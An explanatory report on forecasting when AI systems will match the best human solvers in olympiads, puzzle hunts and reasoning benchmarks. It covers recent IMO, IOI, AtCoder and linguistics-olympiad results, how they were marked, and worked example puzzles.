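# Forecasting when AI systems will match top human performance on open-ended puzzle and reasoning competitions

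## What are these contests, and what would it mean to match the best humans?

Puzzle and reasoning competitions are contests in which people solve unfamiliar problems, alone or in teams, usually within a time limit. Researchers give the same problems to AI models to measure how well they reason, and forecasters use the scores to estimate when AI systems will match the best human solvers. The evidence comes from olympiads, puzzle hunts and benchmarks built from puzzles. One specific forecasting question is whether, by 2030, a team consisting mainly of AI models will complete the MIT Mystery Hunt, a weekend-long puzzle hunt held each January at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

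### Olympiads, puzzle hunts and benchmarks

An olympiad is an international contest for school students, with new problems each year and marking by a jury. The International Mathematical Olympiad began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries, and according to the IMO more than 100 countries now send teams of up to six students. Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a time limit of four and a half hours. They write full proofs worth up to seven points each, for a maximum of 42. The IMO's *General Regulations* (2025) call for problems that no other competition has used, require contestants to work independently, and ban calculators, computers and communication devices from the room. Team leaders and the host country's coordinators assess every script separately and then agree on a score, which the jury approves.

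Programming and linguistics also have olympiads. The International Olympiad in Informatics, for programming, is an annual competition for individual contestants (IOI, *Regulations*, 2024). The International Linguistics Olympiad grew out of what its regulations call the "self-sufficient linguistic problem", which a student can solve from the data provided, without having studied the language.

A puzzle hunt is a team contest of linked puzzles, each with a word or phrase as its answer. Alex Irpan wrote a puzzle a day in March 2026 and turned the set into a one-day online hunt. In his rules, he explains that each puzzle has an underlying pattern or insight, which solvers usually have to find without directions. His hunt limits teams to six people, while the team that won the MIT Mystery Hunt in 2023 had about 150, according to *Caltech Students and Alumni Take on the World’s Hardest Puzzle Hunt*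 (Ehlert, 2023).

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, used to score and compare models. Some benchmarks draw directly on hunts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *PuzzleWorld* from more than 700 puzzles in the archive of Puzzled Pint, a monthly puzzle event. They removed puzzles with an incomplete solution, several valid answers or a physical task, which left 667. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) built *Puzzling-Bench* from 23,777 puzzles on Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where hobbyists post riddles, ciphers and logic problems. A benchmark has no opponents and often no time limit, and its builders decide what to leave out. For instance, a perfect score on PuzzleWorld would not show whether a model can handle physical tasks, because the set has none.

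### A small puzzle from start to finish

Here is an invented hunt-style puzzle, much easier than most real ones. The solver receives only a page with a title and five lines.

> SHORT CHANGE
>
> Saturn, Venus, Neptune, Earth, Uranus, Jupiter, Mercury
>
> Violet, green, red, indigo, blue, yellow
>
> West, south, east
>
> Numbers, Genesis, Deuteronomy, Leviticus
>
> Magenta, black, cyan

A solver might begin by counting the words in each line, but this is a false lead. The counts are seven, six, three, four and three, which become G, F, C, D and C if 1 stands for A, 2 for B and so on. All five letters are names of musical notes, so a team could waste half an hour looking for a tune.

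The solver can start with the third line, which lists the compass points west, south and east but omits north. The other lines are then quick to solve by looking for what is missing: Mars from the planets, orange from the colours of the rainbow, Exodus from the first five books of the Bible, and yellow from the inks in a colour printer. The solver still has to turn the five missing items into one answer, a step that hunters call extraction. In the order of the lines, the missing items are Mars, orange, north, Exodus and yellow, and their initials spell MONEY.

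The title now makes sense, since every line was one item short and money is what one gets change from. In *An advertisement for what puzzle hunts are about*, Evan Chen, who blogs as vEnhance (2023), writes that solvers of a well-made hunt puzzle can tell fairly soon whether they are on the right path, whereas a contestant in a mathematics competition can spend a long time on a fruitless one. Mistakes also show up early. A solver who took pink for the missing colour would read MPNEY and know which line to recheck. Chen adds that designers remove red herrings, so a careful editor would have changed the word counts to eliminate those musical notes.

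In a hunt, MONEY is an intermediate result. Puzzles Wiki, a reference site for hunters, defines a feeder puzzle as one whose answer goes into a metapuzzle, which hunters solve by combining the answers to a group of feeders. Suppose the other three feeders in this group give FREIGHTER, LIEUTENANT and NETWORK, and the metapuzzle is a blank page titled "Count Me In". Each answer contains a number: m-ONE-y, ne-TWO-rk, fr-EIGHT-er and lieu-TEN-ant. The solver takes the first letter of MONEY, the second of NETWORK, the eighth of FREIGHTER and the tenth of LIEUTENANT, which together spell MEET. In a large hunt, that word may itself feed a higher-level puzzle, which hunters call a meta-meta.

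Hunt writers therefore have to settle the answers before they finish the puzzles. vEnhance recalls that the writers of the 2021 MIT Mystery Hunt had a pool of several hundred answers. He started two of his puzzles from only an answer in the pool. For six others, he planned the mechanism first and then received an answer to build towards. "Short Change" would have needed an answer that begins with M and contains ONE.

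These links also let a team skip some puzzles. A team that never solved the FREIGHTER puzzle would still have M, E and T with one letter to find, and could try MEAT, MELT and MEET, since Irpan's rules allow 20 guesses per puzzle. A team can also solve every feeder and then get stuck on the metapuzzle for hours. The share of puzzles that a team (or a model) can solve is therefore only a rough guide to how far it would get in a hunt.

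### What "open-ended" means

Li and colleagues call puzzle hunts open-ended because the solver must work out what the task is before doing it. An olympiad problem can be far harder than "Short Change", but the contestant knows from the start what to prove. Nearly all the difficulty of "Short Change" was in working out that the task was to name the missing item, which was then easy to do with an encyclopedia.

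*PuzzlePlex* (2025), a benchmark of puzzles and games, makes a related distinction between rule-based puzzles such as sudoku, crosswords and chess, which have explicit rules and defined goals, and rule-less ones such as riddles, which lack a clear objective. It includes only rule-based puzzles so that scoring can be objective. Hunt puzzles are open-ended but can still be scored objectively, because the answer is a single word or phrase that anyone with the answer key can check.

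### Why checkable answers suit testing

That combination explains much of the interest in puzzles as tests. Sharma and colleagues call them a natural stress test for language models because each is short and self-contained and has one human-verified answer, yet solving it takes knowledge, lateral thinking and several steps of reasoning. On Puzzling Stack Exchange, the person who posts a puzzle nearly always knows the answer and marks the reply that gets it right. A computer can compare thousands of these answers with a model's replies in minutes and repeat the test for each new model, whereas Olympiad proofs need trained markers to read every line.

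Automatic checking works best when the answers were designed for it. Irpan's site capitalizes each guess, removes everything but the letters and compares the result with the stored answer, so "money!" counts as MONEY. Replies on Puzzling Stack Exchange are ordinary prose, and a plain comparison caught only 45–60% of the answers that Sharma and colleagues finally scored as correct, even after they standardized punctuation and number words. When the comparison found no match, they had a language model judge whether the two answers meant the same thing. They also report an estimate, from a contributor to the paper who knows the site, that about 5% of the puzzles have more than one valid answer. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the reasoning was correct, because a lucky guess scores the same as a solution.

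### Four standards of "matching"

When people claim that an AI system has matched humans in a contest, they may mean very different things: that it beat the average participant, reached a medal threshold, equalled the best human score, or won or finished the live event under the event's own rules.

The number of points needed for a gold medal at the IMO depends on how that year's contestants did. Under the regulations, the jury can give medals to at most half the contestants, unless two-thirds of the jury agree to exceed that limit, and the ratio of gold to silver to bronze must be roughly 1:2:3. In 2026, 55 of 666 contestants won gold, about one in twelve, compared with 72 of 630 the year before, about one in nine (Myers, 2026, *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*). Perfect scores are much rarer. Only a few contestants get one each year, and sometimes only one or none.

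In a hypothetical olympiad, 600 students score an average of 15 out of 42, gold starts at 30 and the best student scores 42. The day after the contest, a company gives the problems to its model, lets it use a computer, and hires former medallists to mark its answers, which they give 33 points.

| Standard | What it takes in the invented olympiad | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the average participant | More than 15 points | Passes with 33 |
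| Reach a medal threshold | 30 points for gold | Passes with 33 |
| Equal the best human score | 42 points | Fails by 9 points |
| Win or finish the live event under its rules | An official entry, no computer, first place | Fails, having never entered |

The company could truthfully announce a gold-medal score. If the markers had awarded the model 42, it would also have matched the best student, but it still would not be in the official ranking.

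Puzzle hunts give no medals, so researchers have to define an intermediate level of performance some other way. Li and colleagues used three tiers of human solver: novices who had never taken part in a hunt, enthusiasts who had an interest in hunts or had attended a session or two, and experts from the top teams at Puzzled Pint. Puzzled Pint caters to beginner and intermediate teams, so matching those experts on its puzzles would not show that a model could keep up with the winners of a much harder hunt. Finishing a hunt is also different from winning it. In the MIT Mystery Hunt, the first team to find a hidden coin wins, but a team that reaches the end later has still completed the hunt. Irpan's hunt forbids entrants to have a language model solve a puzzle or a significant part of one, so a team of AI models could not legitimately win it, however good they were.

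### Terms for measuring and forecasting

The most common score for a model is pass@1, the share of problems it answers correctly on a single attempt. Allowing more attempts raises the score quickly. If a model had an independent 30% chance of solving a puzzle on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in ten tries would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The real gain is smaller because attempts at the same puzzle are seldom independent, and a model that misreads a puzzle once will often misread it again. Even so, a best-of-ten score is not comparable to a pass@1 score.

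A harness is the software that gives a model prompts, memory and tools during a test. Sharma and colleagues ran nine models through two harnesses with tools switched off. Each harness put its own instructions before the puzzle. Letting the same models search the web and run programs would in effect make it a different test.

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, which may let the model recall an answer it could not have worked out. New problems are the best protection, and olympiads set them every year. Li and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorised the PuzzleWorld puzzles and found none. Sharma and colleagues set apart 254 puzzles that users posted on or after 1 May 2026, after the training data for six of their nine models ended. They consider this check useful but not decisive, because only 56 of those puzzles were in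 their main test set and a change in scores could also mean that recent puzzles are easier or harder than old ones.

Frontier models are the most capable AI models available at a given date. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. In this report, that means a score of 90% or more unless stated otherwise.

To estimate how long saturation takes, forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often or how soon an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. The cases they choose form the reference class. Suppose a forecaster picks ten old benchmarks. Models saturated seven of them after an average of two years, and the other three are still unsaturated after four years. Those three are censored cases, meaning that the event hasn't happened yet and only a minimum duration is known. Dropping them would leave an average of two years, which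 is too short.

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether a forecasting question resolves yes or no. "An AI team completes the MIT Mystery Hunt by 2030" does not specify how much the team's human members may do, whether solving the puzzles after the event counts, or whether the January 2030 hunt falls within the deadline. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about AI could still give very different probabilities if they read the question differently.

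## How quickly did AI systems reach the top of mathematics and programming olympiads?

AI systems went from a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 to reported perfect scores in July 2026. In programming, they went from the middle of the field at the International Olympiad in Informatics in 2024 to first place in both divisions of the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual contest in Japan for some of the world's best competitive programmers. The conditions behind these results varied widely. Some systems had days to solve problems that students had to finish in hours, and some companies chose their own markers.

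### The IMO in 2024 and 2025

In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six IMO problems and scored 28 points (Google DeepMind, 2025). That was a silver-medal score, one point short of gold. The students had nine hours in all, while Google's systems took two to three days, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). People first had to translate the problems by hand into a formal language, a step that Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, contrasts with the following year's result. Google asked two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, to mark the proofs. The IMO did not certify the score, and it only began to work officially with AI developers in 2025, according to a Reuters report in GDN Online.

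At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, solving five problems fully and getting no points on the sixth. This was the minimum score for gold, and five students had perfect scores. Google's result was official because IMO coordinators marked its proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. Its system, a version of Gemini Deep Think, read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit. OpenAI didn't enter the competition, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), but ran its own model on the problems. Three former IMO medallists marked that model's work, according to a chat thread in the Lean community archive (2025), which also links to the proofs.

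Neither company said how much computing it used. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Google's system explored several lines of argument in parallel and had extra thinking time. Google also gave it a collection of past solutions and some hints on how to approach IMO problems. Students can't bring notes like these into the exam room, although a well-trained contestant will remember much of the same material.

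The jump from 2024 may have been smaller than it looked. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* cites tests of models available before the 2025 contest. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had four attempts at each problem and was scored on the best one. It solved one fairly difficult problem and earned much of the credit on two easier ones. On this reading, Deep Think only realised potential that public models already had. A later result supports this view. Two researchers, Huang and Yang, reached a gold-level score on the 2025 problems by having publicly available models check and revise their own proofs.

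### From formal proofs to self-checking

AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A proof that passes the check is correct, provided that the Lean version of the problem matches the original. Developers can also use the check to generate large amounts of reliable training data. The drawback is that a person or a program must first translate each problem into Lean.

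A model that writes proofs in ordinary language avoids this step but loses the guarantee. It can produce a fluent argument with a hole in the middle, and no program can reliably find the hole. Developers therefore have models check proofs as well as write them. A team at NVIDIA, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe in detail how they did this for the 2026 IMO. Their system used three versions of one language model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, without internet access or any other tools. It worked on each problem as follows:

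1. The three versions wrote 384 proofs between them, under eight sets of instructions. One set asked for a plan built from smaller results, for example, and another for a search for counterexamples.
2. Two of the versions judged every proof eight times each. A proof passed only if all 16 judgments found it complete and correct.
3. If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the best ones, added the judges' criticisms and asked for 192 revised proofs. It could repeat this until it had completed eight rounds.
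4. All three versions then marked each finalist out of seven, 16 times each, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average.

The rule in step 2 is deliberately strict. Moshkov and colleagues tested it on 300 proofs from their practice problems, using a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to decide which proofs were correct. The rule accepted about 1% of the incorrect proofs but also rejected 81% of the correct ones. When they required only 14 favourable judgments out of 16, the share of incorrect proofs accepted rose to 17%. Rejecting a correct proof only delays the system, because the proof stays in the pool and can still be submitted later, whereas accepting an incorrect one ends the search. One of the 25 proofs that passed the strict rule depended on an invalid step, even though it had received full marks in all 16 judgments.

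### The perfect scores of 2026

In July 2026, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores on that year's IMO problems: Huawei, with a system called Celia, and the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), with a model called dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks. According to The Straits Times, companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time. RedNote said that the IMO's organisers marked the solutions and that the rules prohibited all human intervention. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reported that this included hints, edits and choosing between several solutions.

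Both perfect scores are company claims. AFP took the students' results from the IMO's scoreboard but relied on the companies for the AI results, and no public confirmation from the IMO had been found by early October 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat noted that the companies had not published enough detail to compare how much computing they used or how many attempts they made. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) described dots-note-3.0 as the lightest model in its family, but even a small model can use a lot of computing if it makes thousands of attempts.

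NVIDIA's system took part officially in the 2026 IMO, which shows that official marking for companies existed that year. IMO graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold threshold, with full marks on Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 and one point on each of the other two. Moshkov and colleagues published the submitted proofs along with the time and hardware used for each problem.

Other people ran private tests on the same problems. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, tried four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reported that agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the answers. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a test of eight models in Cline, a coding tool, and includes costs and full traces. Plushcap's summary of that post, under the same title, gives the scores and explains that the judges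 were also AI models. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) covers five models, each in three harnesses, one of which is AutoFyn.

| Test of the 2026 IMO problems | Who marked the proofs | Score out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei and RedNote | IMO organisers, according to RedNote | 42 each |
| NVIDIA | Official IMO graders | 30 |
| Das | Agents based on Claude | 42 for all four models |
| Cline | Two AI models, with a third to settle disagreements | 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 41 for Claude Fable 5, 30 for DeepSeek V4 Flash |
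| AutoFyn | An AI model, with three past IMO medallists reviewing its audits | 42 for Claude Fable 5, 32.0 for GLM 5.2 |

The private tests by Das and Cline depend on AI markers, which can score proofs too high. When Moshkov and colleagues had a jury of outside models mark NVIDIA's IMO proofs, the total was about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6. Correcting for an error of that size would put DeepSeek V4 Flash below the gold threshold, and a proof with a perfect score from an AI marker could still be flawed.

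AutoFyn's test is more convincing because it gave zero to any proof with a gap in an essential step, and because olympiad medalists reviewed the marking. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems both in AutoFyn and in Anthropic's own coding agent. The weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs in the same two harnesses, and NVIDIA's system got only one point on it. Even without a statement from the IMO, the best models could therefore probably solve the whole paper by the summer of 2026. At most, they could have tied with the seven students who scored the maximum of 42.

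### The Putnam competition

There is much less evidence from the Putnam competition, an annual mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Moshkov and colleagues mention that Nomos, a specially trained model with a harness, achieved "top results" on the problems from December 2025, but they don't give its score or rank, or say who marked the work. Nomos wrote many solutions in parallel, scored them and merged the results, but did not revise its solutions in response to criticism.

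*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a harness that makes a model solve, review and revise in separate sessions. The system solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark of past Putnam problems written in formal language. Lean checked every proof, so the marking is reliable. But the problems are old, and the model may have benefited from seeing them or their solutions in training.

### Programming contests

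Marking causes fewer disputes in programming because a computer runs each program on hidden test cases and awards the points. OpenAI's system placed in the 49th percentile on the 2024 IOI problems, narrowly missing a bronze medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). A year later, OpenAI's system outscored all but five of the 330 human participants.

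In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours, and a problem counts only if their program passes every test. At the 2025 World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12, and a more experimental model solved the last after nine submissions. No human team solved that problem. Wrong submissions add penalty time, but this only breaks ties between teams that solved the same number of problems, so OpenAI would still have placed first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold level, which means a place in the top four.

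IOI and ICPC contestants are students. The AtCoder finals bring together 12 of the strongest competitive programmers of any age, so their results are a better guide to the limits of human performance. The finals have two divisions. In the algorithm division, contestants write programs that compute exact answers to mathematically hard problems. In the heuristic division, they work on a single problem that is too hard to solve perfectly, and the program with the best score wins.

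In 2025, OpenAI's model led the heuristic final for most of its ten hours but came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho. His score was about 9.5% higher, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Sakana AI later reported that its agent had won a regular four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 human participants. That contest had a larger field than the finals but was open to anyone, and the agent used several companies' frontier models.

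OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in 2026. These were exhibition matches within the official contests (*World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, 2026; *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, 2026), and OpenAI was also a sponsor. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem they expected to favour humans, but after two days of competition the result was not close. Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score, though he stressed that this was hard to estimate.

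The algorithm final had five problems worth a total of 8,300 points. OpenAI's system solved all of them within the seven hours, and the best human scored 4,300. No human solved Problem C or E. After two hours and several attempts, the system had not solved D or E, and it needed about three hours to solve D. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said during the contest that its system usually finished earlier AtCoder problem sets in under an hour. He also said that OpenAI could not have solved most of the 2026 problems six months earlier. By his account, the system had no internet access and used a model comparable to GPT-5.6, plus a small harness for applying more computing during the contest. The Decoder does not report how much computing it used.

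NVIDIA published far more about its attempt at the 2026 IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) reports a score of 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best student and a gold threshold of 361.12. NVIDIA ran the system during the contest, before the problems became public. The system had the same time limits as the students, the same limit of 50 submissions per problem and no internet access. But NVIDIA was not an official contestant and the IOI did not supervise the run, so the result depends on the company's word that it followed the rules.

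The margin over the best student is also uncertain because the system's scores vary between runs. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran a more general version of their system on the same problems five times. Its scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with the lowest just below the best student's. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* reports a higher result, full marks for the open model Kimi K3 on the 2026 IOI problems.

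### Is the comparison with human contestants fair?

Giving AI systems the same time limit as students does little to equalise the contest, because a student works alone while a company can run hundreds of processors at once. NVIDIA's IMO run used almost 4,800 GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of processor that runs AI models), an average of about 530 GPUs over the nine hours of the contest. In an hour, that many GPUs can do work that would take a single GPU weeks. The system started with 384 proofs of each problem, while a student has time to write perhaps one or two. At the IOI, NVIDIA used up to 760 GPUs and generated 1,800 programs per problem, from which it chose 50 to submit.

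The objection applies most strongly to NVIDIA's IOI result. On the previous year's problems, the general version of its large model scored 304 on average with one program per problem, well short of the gold threshold of 438.3. It reached 502 after five rounds of generating programs, submitting the most promising ones and using the scores to improve the next batch. Students may also make 50 submissions and see their scores, so 304 is too low for a fair comparison, but they can't choose their submissions from 1,800 finished programs as the model's system did. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their result as a comparison of systems under the same rules, not with equal resources.

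Extra attempts are less of an advantage at the IMO, where each contestant submits one solution per problem and gets no feedback. A system that writes 384 proofs still has to pick out a correct one without help, whereas in a best-of-ten benchmark score the tester picks out the correct answer afterwards. Extra time also did little for NVIDIA's system, which found each of its six submitted proofs within 100 minutes of the start of the session and nothing better before the deadline. When the team let it continue, it took almost four more hours to find an improved solution to Problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave four points out of seven.

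Adding proofs from a differently trained version of a model helped more than adding proofs from the same version. Moshkov and colleagues tested both on 30 practice problems worth 210 points. When they raised the number of first-round proofs by one version from 128 to 256 per problem, the score rose only from 135 to 139. When they instead added 64 proofs by a version with different training, using about the same amount of compute, it rose to 159.

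Strong results also now cost far less than NVIDIA's hardware would suggest, so hardware alone can't explain them. In Cline's test, Claude Fable 5's best run scored 41 points for about $17, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its 30 for 12 cents. AI judges marked both, and DeepSeek's score is only one point above the gold threshold, so it might not earn gold under official marking. Claude Fable 5 would still be ten points above the threshold if its score were two points too high, and many students could afford the $17.

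Whether the remaining inequality matters depends on the question. These contests can show whether a system can produce correct solutions before the deadline, and for that purpose the hardware is just part of the cost. A forecast about completing a contest needs this kind of evidence, together with an estimate of what a team would be willing to spend. The contests can't show that a machine reasons more efficiently than a person, because there is no agreed way to compare GPU-hours with hours of human thought.

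## Can models work out rules that nobody has stated?

In all the mathematics and programming contests where AI systems reached the top, contestants are told the rules. A solver can therefore check each step and reject any that breaks a rule.

Inferring a rule from examples is less secure, because more than one rule always fits. After 2, 4 and 8, the next number could be 16, if each number is double the last, or 14, if the gaps grow by two. A fourth number would rule out at least one of these, but other rules would still fit. Solvers must look for the simplest rule that covers all the examples, then test it on any information they have not yet used. Much of the work in a hunt puzzle such as "Short Change" is inferring rules in this way.

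In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) point out that reasoning in language models is usually tested with mathematics and code, which supply the rules in advance. They instead tested models on the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL), where students work out the grammar of languages they have almost certainly never seen. The ARC-AGI benchmarks test a similar ability with coloured grids and games, and use no language.

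### A small translation problem

Here is a problem in an invented language, far easier than anything at the IOL.

> 1. *tumo sela*: The child sleeps.
> 2. *tumo sesela*: The children sleep.
> 3. *tumora kipu*: The dog slept.
> 4. *pani sela kipun*: The child sees the dog.
> 5. *panira kikipu selan*: The dogs saw the child.
>
> Translate: The children saw the dogs.

The rule that fits both nouns is to repeat the first syllable to make the plural. The first two sentences differ only in *sela* and *sesela*, and sentence 5 has *kikipu* for "dogs". A hasty solver might infer from the first two sentences alone that *se-* marks the plural, and translate "dogs" as *sekipu*.

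The solver can work out the rest by comparing the sentences. The verb comes first in every sentence and takes *-ra* only when the action is in the past. In sentences 4 and 5, the last word names the one being seen, and it ends in *-n*. The answer is therefore *panira sesela kikipun*. *Kikipun* appears nowhere in the data, so the solver has to build it from two rules.

Linguists call this a Rosetta stone problem, after the stone whose parallel texts helped scholars read Egyptian hieroglyphs. Other IOL problems give the translations in scrambled order, and the solver must first match them up. In both types, contestants must also explain the rules they found, using only school terms such as "suffix" or "verb". The jury gives separate points for the answers and for each main rule, so a student who guessed *kikipun* but could not explain why would lose marks.

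### The 2026 linguistics olympiad

The 2026 IOL took place in Bucharest, with 255 contestants from 46 countries. Each had six hours for five problems worth 20 points apiece. The problems covered spelling and sounds in Central Alaskan Yup'ik, colour words in Yélî Dnye, sentence structure in Iquito, family terms in Sakurabiat and verb forms in Komnzo. The problem committee prefers languages with few speakers and little published material, so that no contestant starts with an advantage.

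Sánchez and colleagues ran an open competition for small models in the month before the olympiad. Members of the IOL jury and problem committee uploaded the confidential problems, and neither the entrants nor the other organisers could see them. Each entry ran without internet access on a single modest GPU for at most 30 minutes. The researchers also ran 15 existing models, including leading commercial ones, without these limits.

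They then gave members of the official jury the work of five systems: the two commercial models with the best automatic scores (Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash), two entries from the open competition, and a combination of four mid-size open models. For the combination, the researchers took whichever model's answer to each task scored best against the official solution. No real team could choose its answers that way, so the combination is an upper limit for those four models.

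The jurors used the same marking schemes as for the students and did not know which system had written which solution. At least two jurors marked each problem independently, then settled any differences in their marks. They knew the solutions came from AI systems because they marked them separately, in the week after the olympiad.

| System | Jury score out of 100 | Automatic score out of 100 | Equivalent standing among the students |
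|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 | Gold medal, fourth place |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | 56.4 | Silver medal |
| Four mid-size open models combined | 20.3 | 33.5 | Below an honourable mention |
| Winner of the open competition | 5.9 | 19.8 | Bottom 5% |
| Eleventh in the open competition | 2.5 | 14.6 | Bottom 5% |

The lowest gold medal was at 70.0 points, the lowest silver at 58.4 and the lowest honourable mention at 35.3. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9.5 points above the gold threshold, but three students scored higher, and it was not an official contestant. Gemini 3.6 Flash was only 2.1 points above the silver threshold and could have fallen below it by missing a single rule in one problem.

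Earlier studies had found that even the strongest models did badly on such problems, so a gold-level score was new. The score may also understate what AI systems could do at the time, because Sánchez and colleagues left out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which requires data retention. But the sample is small, with five problems split into 14 tasks, and the researchers warn against reading much into small differences between automatic scores.

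The problems were confidential, so the models could not have memorised the solutions, but they could still have learned something about the languages. Short Wikipedia articles exist for all five languages, and small amounts of Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye text appear in collections of web pages. To test this, the researchers removed the language names and background notes from the problems and ran seven models again. Claude's automatic score fell by 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 15-point loss to a 10-point gain. None of the seven models' scores changed significantly.

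Among the languages, only Yélî Dnye showed a significant drop, of 5.8 points on average. The name helps with part of that problem, because *dnye* means "language" and one item asks for the translation of *nkéli dnye*, "English language". Yélî Dnye was also the problem on which Claude scored lowest under the jury's marking, with 10.5 points out of 20. Knowledge of the languages therefore can't explain much of the result, although the intervals are wide enough to allow for a moderate effect.

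### What the jury found wrong

The jurors mainly complained that the models explained each question separately, while good students find one compact set of rules for the whole problem. In the Yélî Dnye problem, Gemini first wrote that the language makes nouns for objects by doubling colour words. In response to a later question directly about where colour words come from, it correctly wrote that some come from doubling and others from a comparison, but it left its earlier answers unchanged.

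Part of this fault comes from the test's design. The researchers gave the models each task separately and asked for an explanation every time, whereas a student sees all the questions before writing one solution. A model that saw the whole problem at once might have noticed the contradiction.

Other mistakes are harder to blame on the set-up. Both frontier models missed some broad patterns that students found. For example, no system identified the *-a-* that marks a less recent past in Komnzo verbs. The frontier models also produced rules that were too complicated. The stem of the Komnzo verb for "call" is the single letter *s*, but Gemini gave it as *näs* and then added a sound change to account for the missing *n* in *zwäsath*. Any rule inferred from a few examples carries this risk, because a solver who starts with the wrong rule can usually save it by adding an exception, just as someone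 who believed in the plural *se-* could declare *kikipu* irregular.

The models also wrote too much. They narrated their reasoning, which the IOL tells contestants not to do, and gave an example sentence where the jury wanted the rule. Claude and Gemini used technical terms such as "iambic feet" but did not always complete the analysis behind them. The weaker systems made cruder errors, such as inventing words and sounds absent from the data and hedging with "typically" where the data supported a firm rule. The winner of the open competition described *th* as a suffix in *thafa*, although it comes at the beginning of the word.

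Even so, models and students tended to struggle with the same things. Sánchez and colleagues compared how often each group earned each mark in the grading schemes and found a correlation of 0.57. The match was far from exact, and the models did relatively better on Komnzo while the students did relatively better on Iquito. A model that earns a medal may still miss a rule that many students would see, so people and models could gain from working together.

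### Why automatic scoring overrated the weak systems

The automatic score is the geometric mean of two measures (the square root of their product). Exact match gives credit only for a completely correct answer, while chrF gives partial credit for runs of letters that the answer shares with the official one.

In the invented language, *sekipu* would fail on exact match but earn substantial credit under chrF because it ends in the same four letters as *kikipu*, even though the person who wrote it had not found the plural rule. A system can also earn chrF credit by copying words from the question. The winner of the open competition scored 12.4 on exact match and 31.6 on chrF, which combine to 19.8. The jury, which also required correct explanations, gave it 5.9.

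The same difference helped strong systems. The jury gives points for a correct rule even when the final answer contains a slip, but the program does not score explanations. Claude and Gemini each scored about 4 points higher with the jury than with the program, while the three weaker systems scored 12 to 14 points lower.

Both methods ranked the five systems in the same order, so automatic scoring may be good enough to tell which of two models is better, but it is a poor guide to medals. The combination of open models had an automatic score of 33.5, within two points of an honourable mention, but was actually 15 points short. Gemini would have missed its silver medal under automatic scoring. Earlier claims about models and linguistics olympiads mostly rest on automatic scores.

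### From coloured grids to games without instructions

François Chollet, an AI researcher, created ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC-AGI benchmarks, in 2019. The name stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence. Each task shows a few pairs of input and output grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver has to work out how the inputs become the outputs and then draw the output for a new input.

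In an invented task, every input contains several coloured shapes, and every output keeps only one of them. In the first two input-output pairs, the shape kept is both the largest and the furthest left. In the third pair, the largest shape is on the right, and it is still the one kept. A solver who checks all three pairs will keep the largest shape in the test grid, while one who stopped after two might wrongly keep the leftmost.

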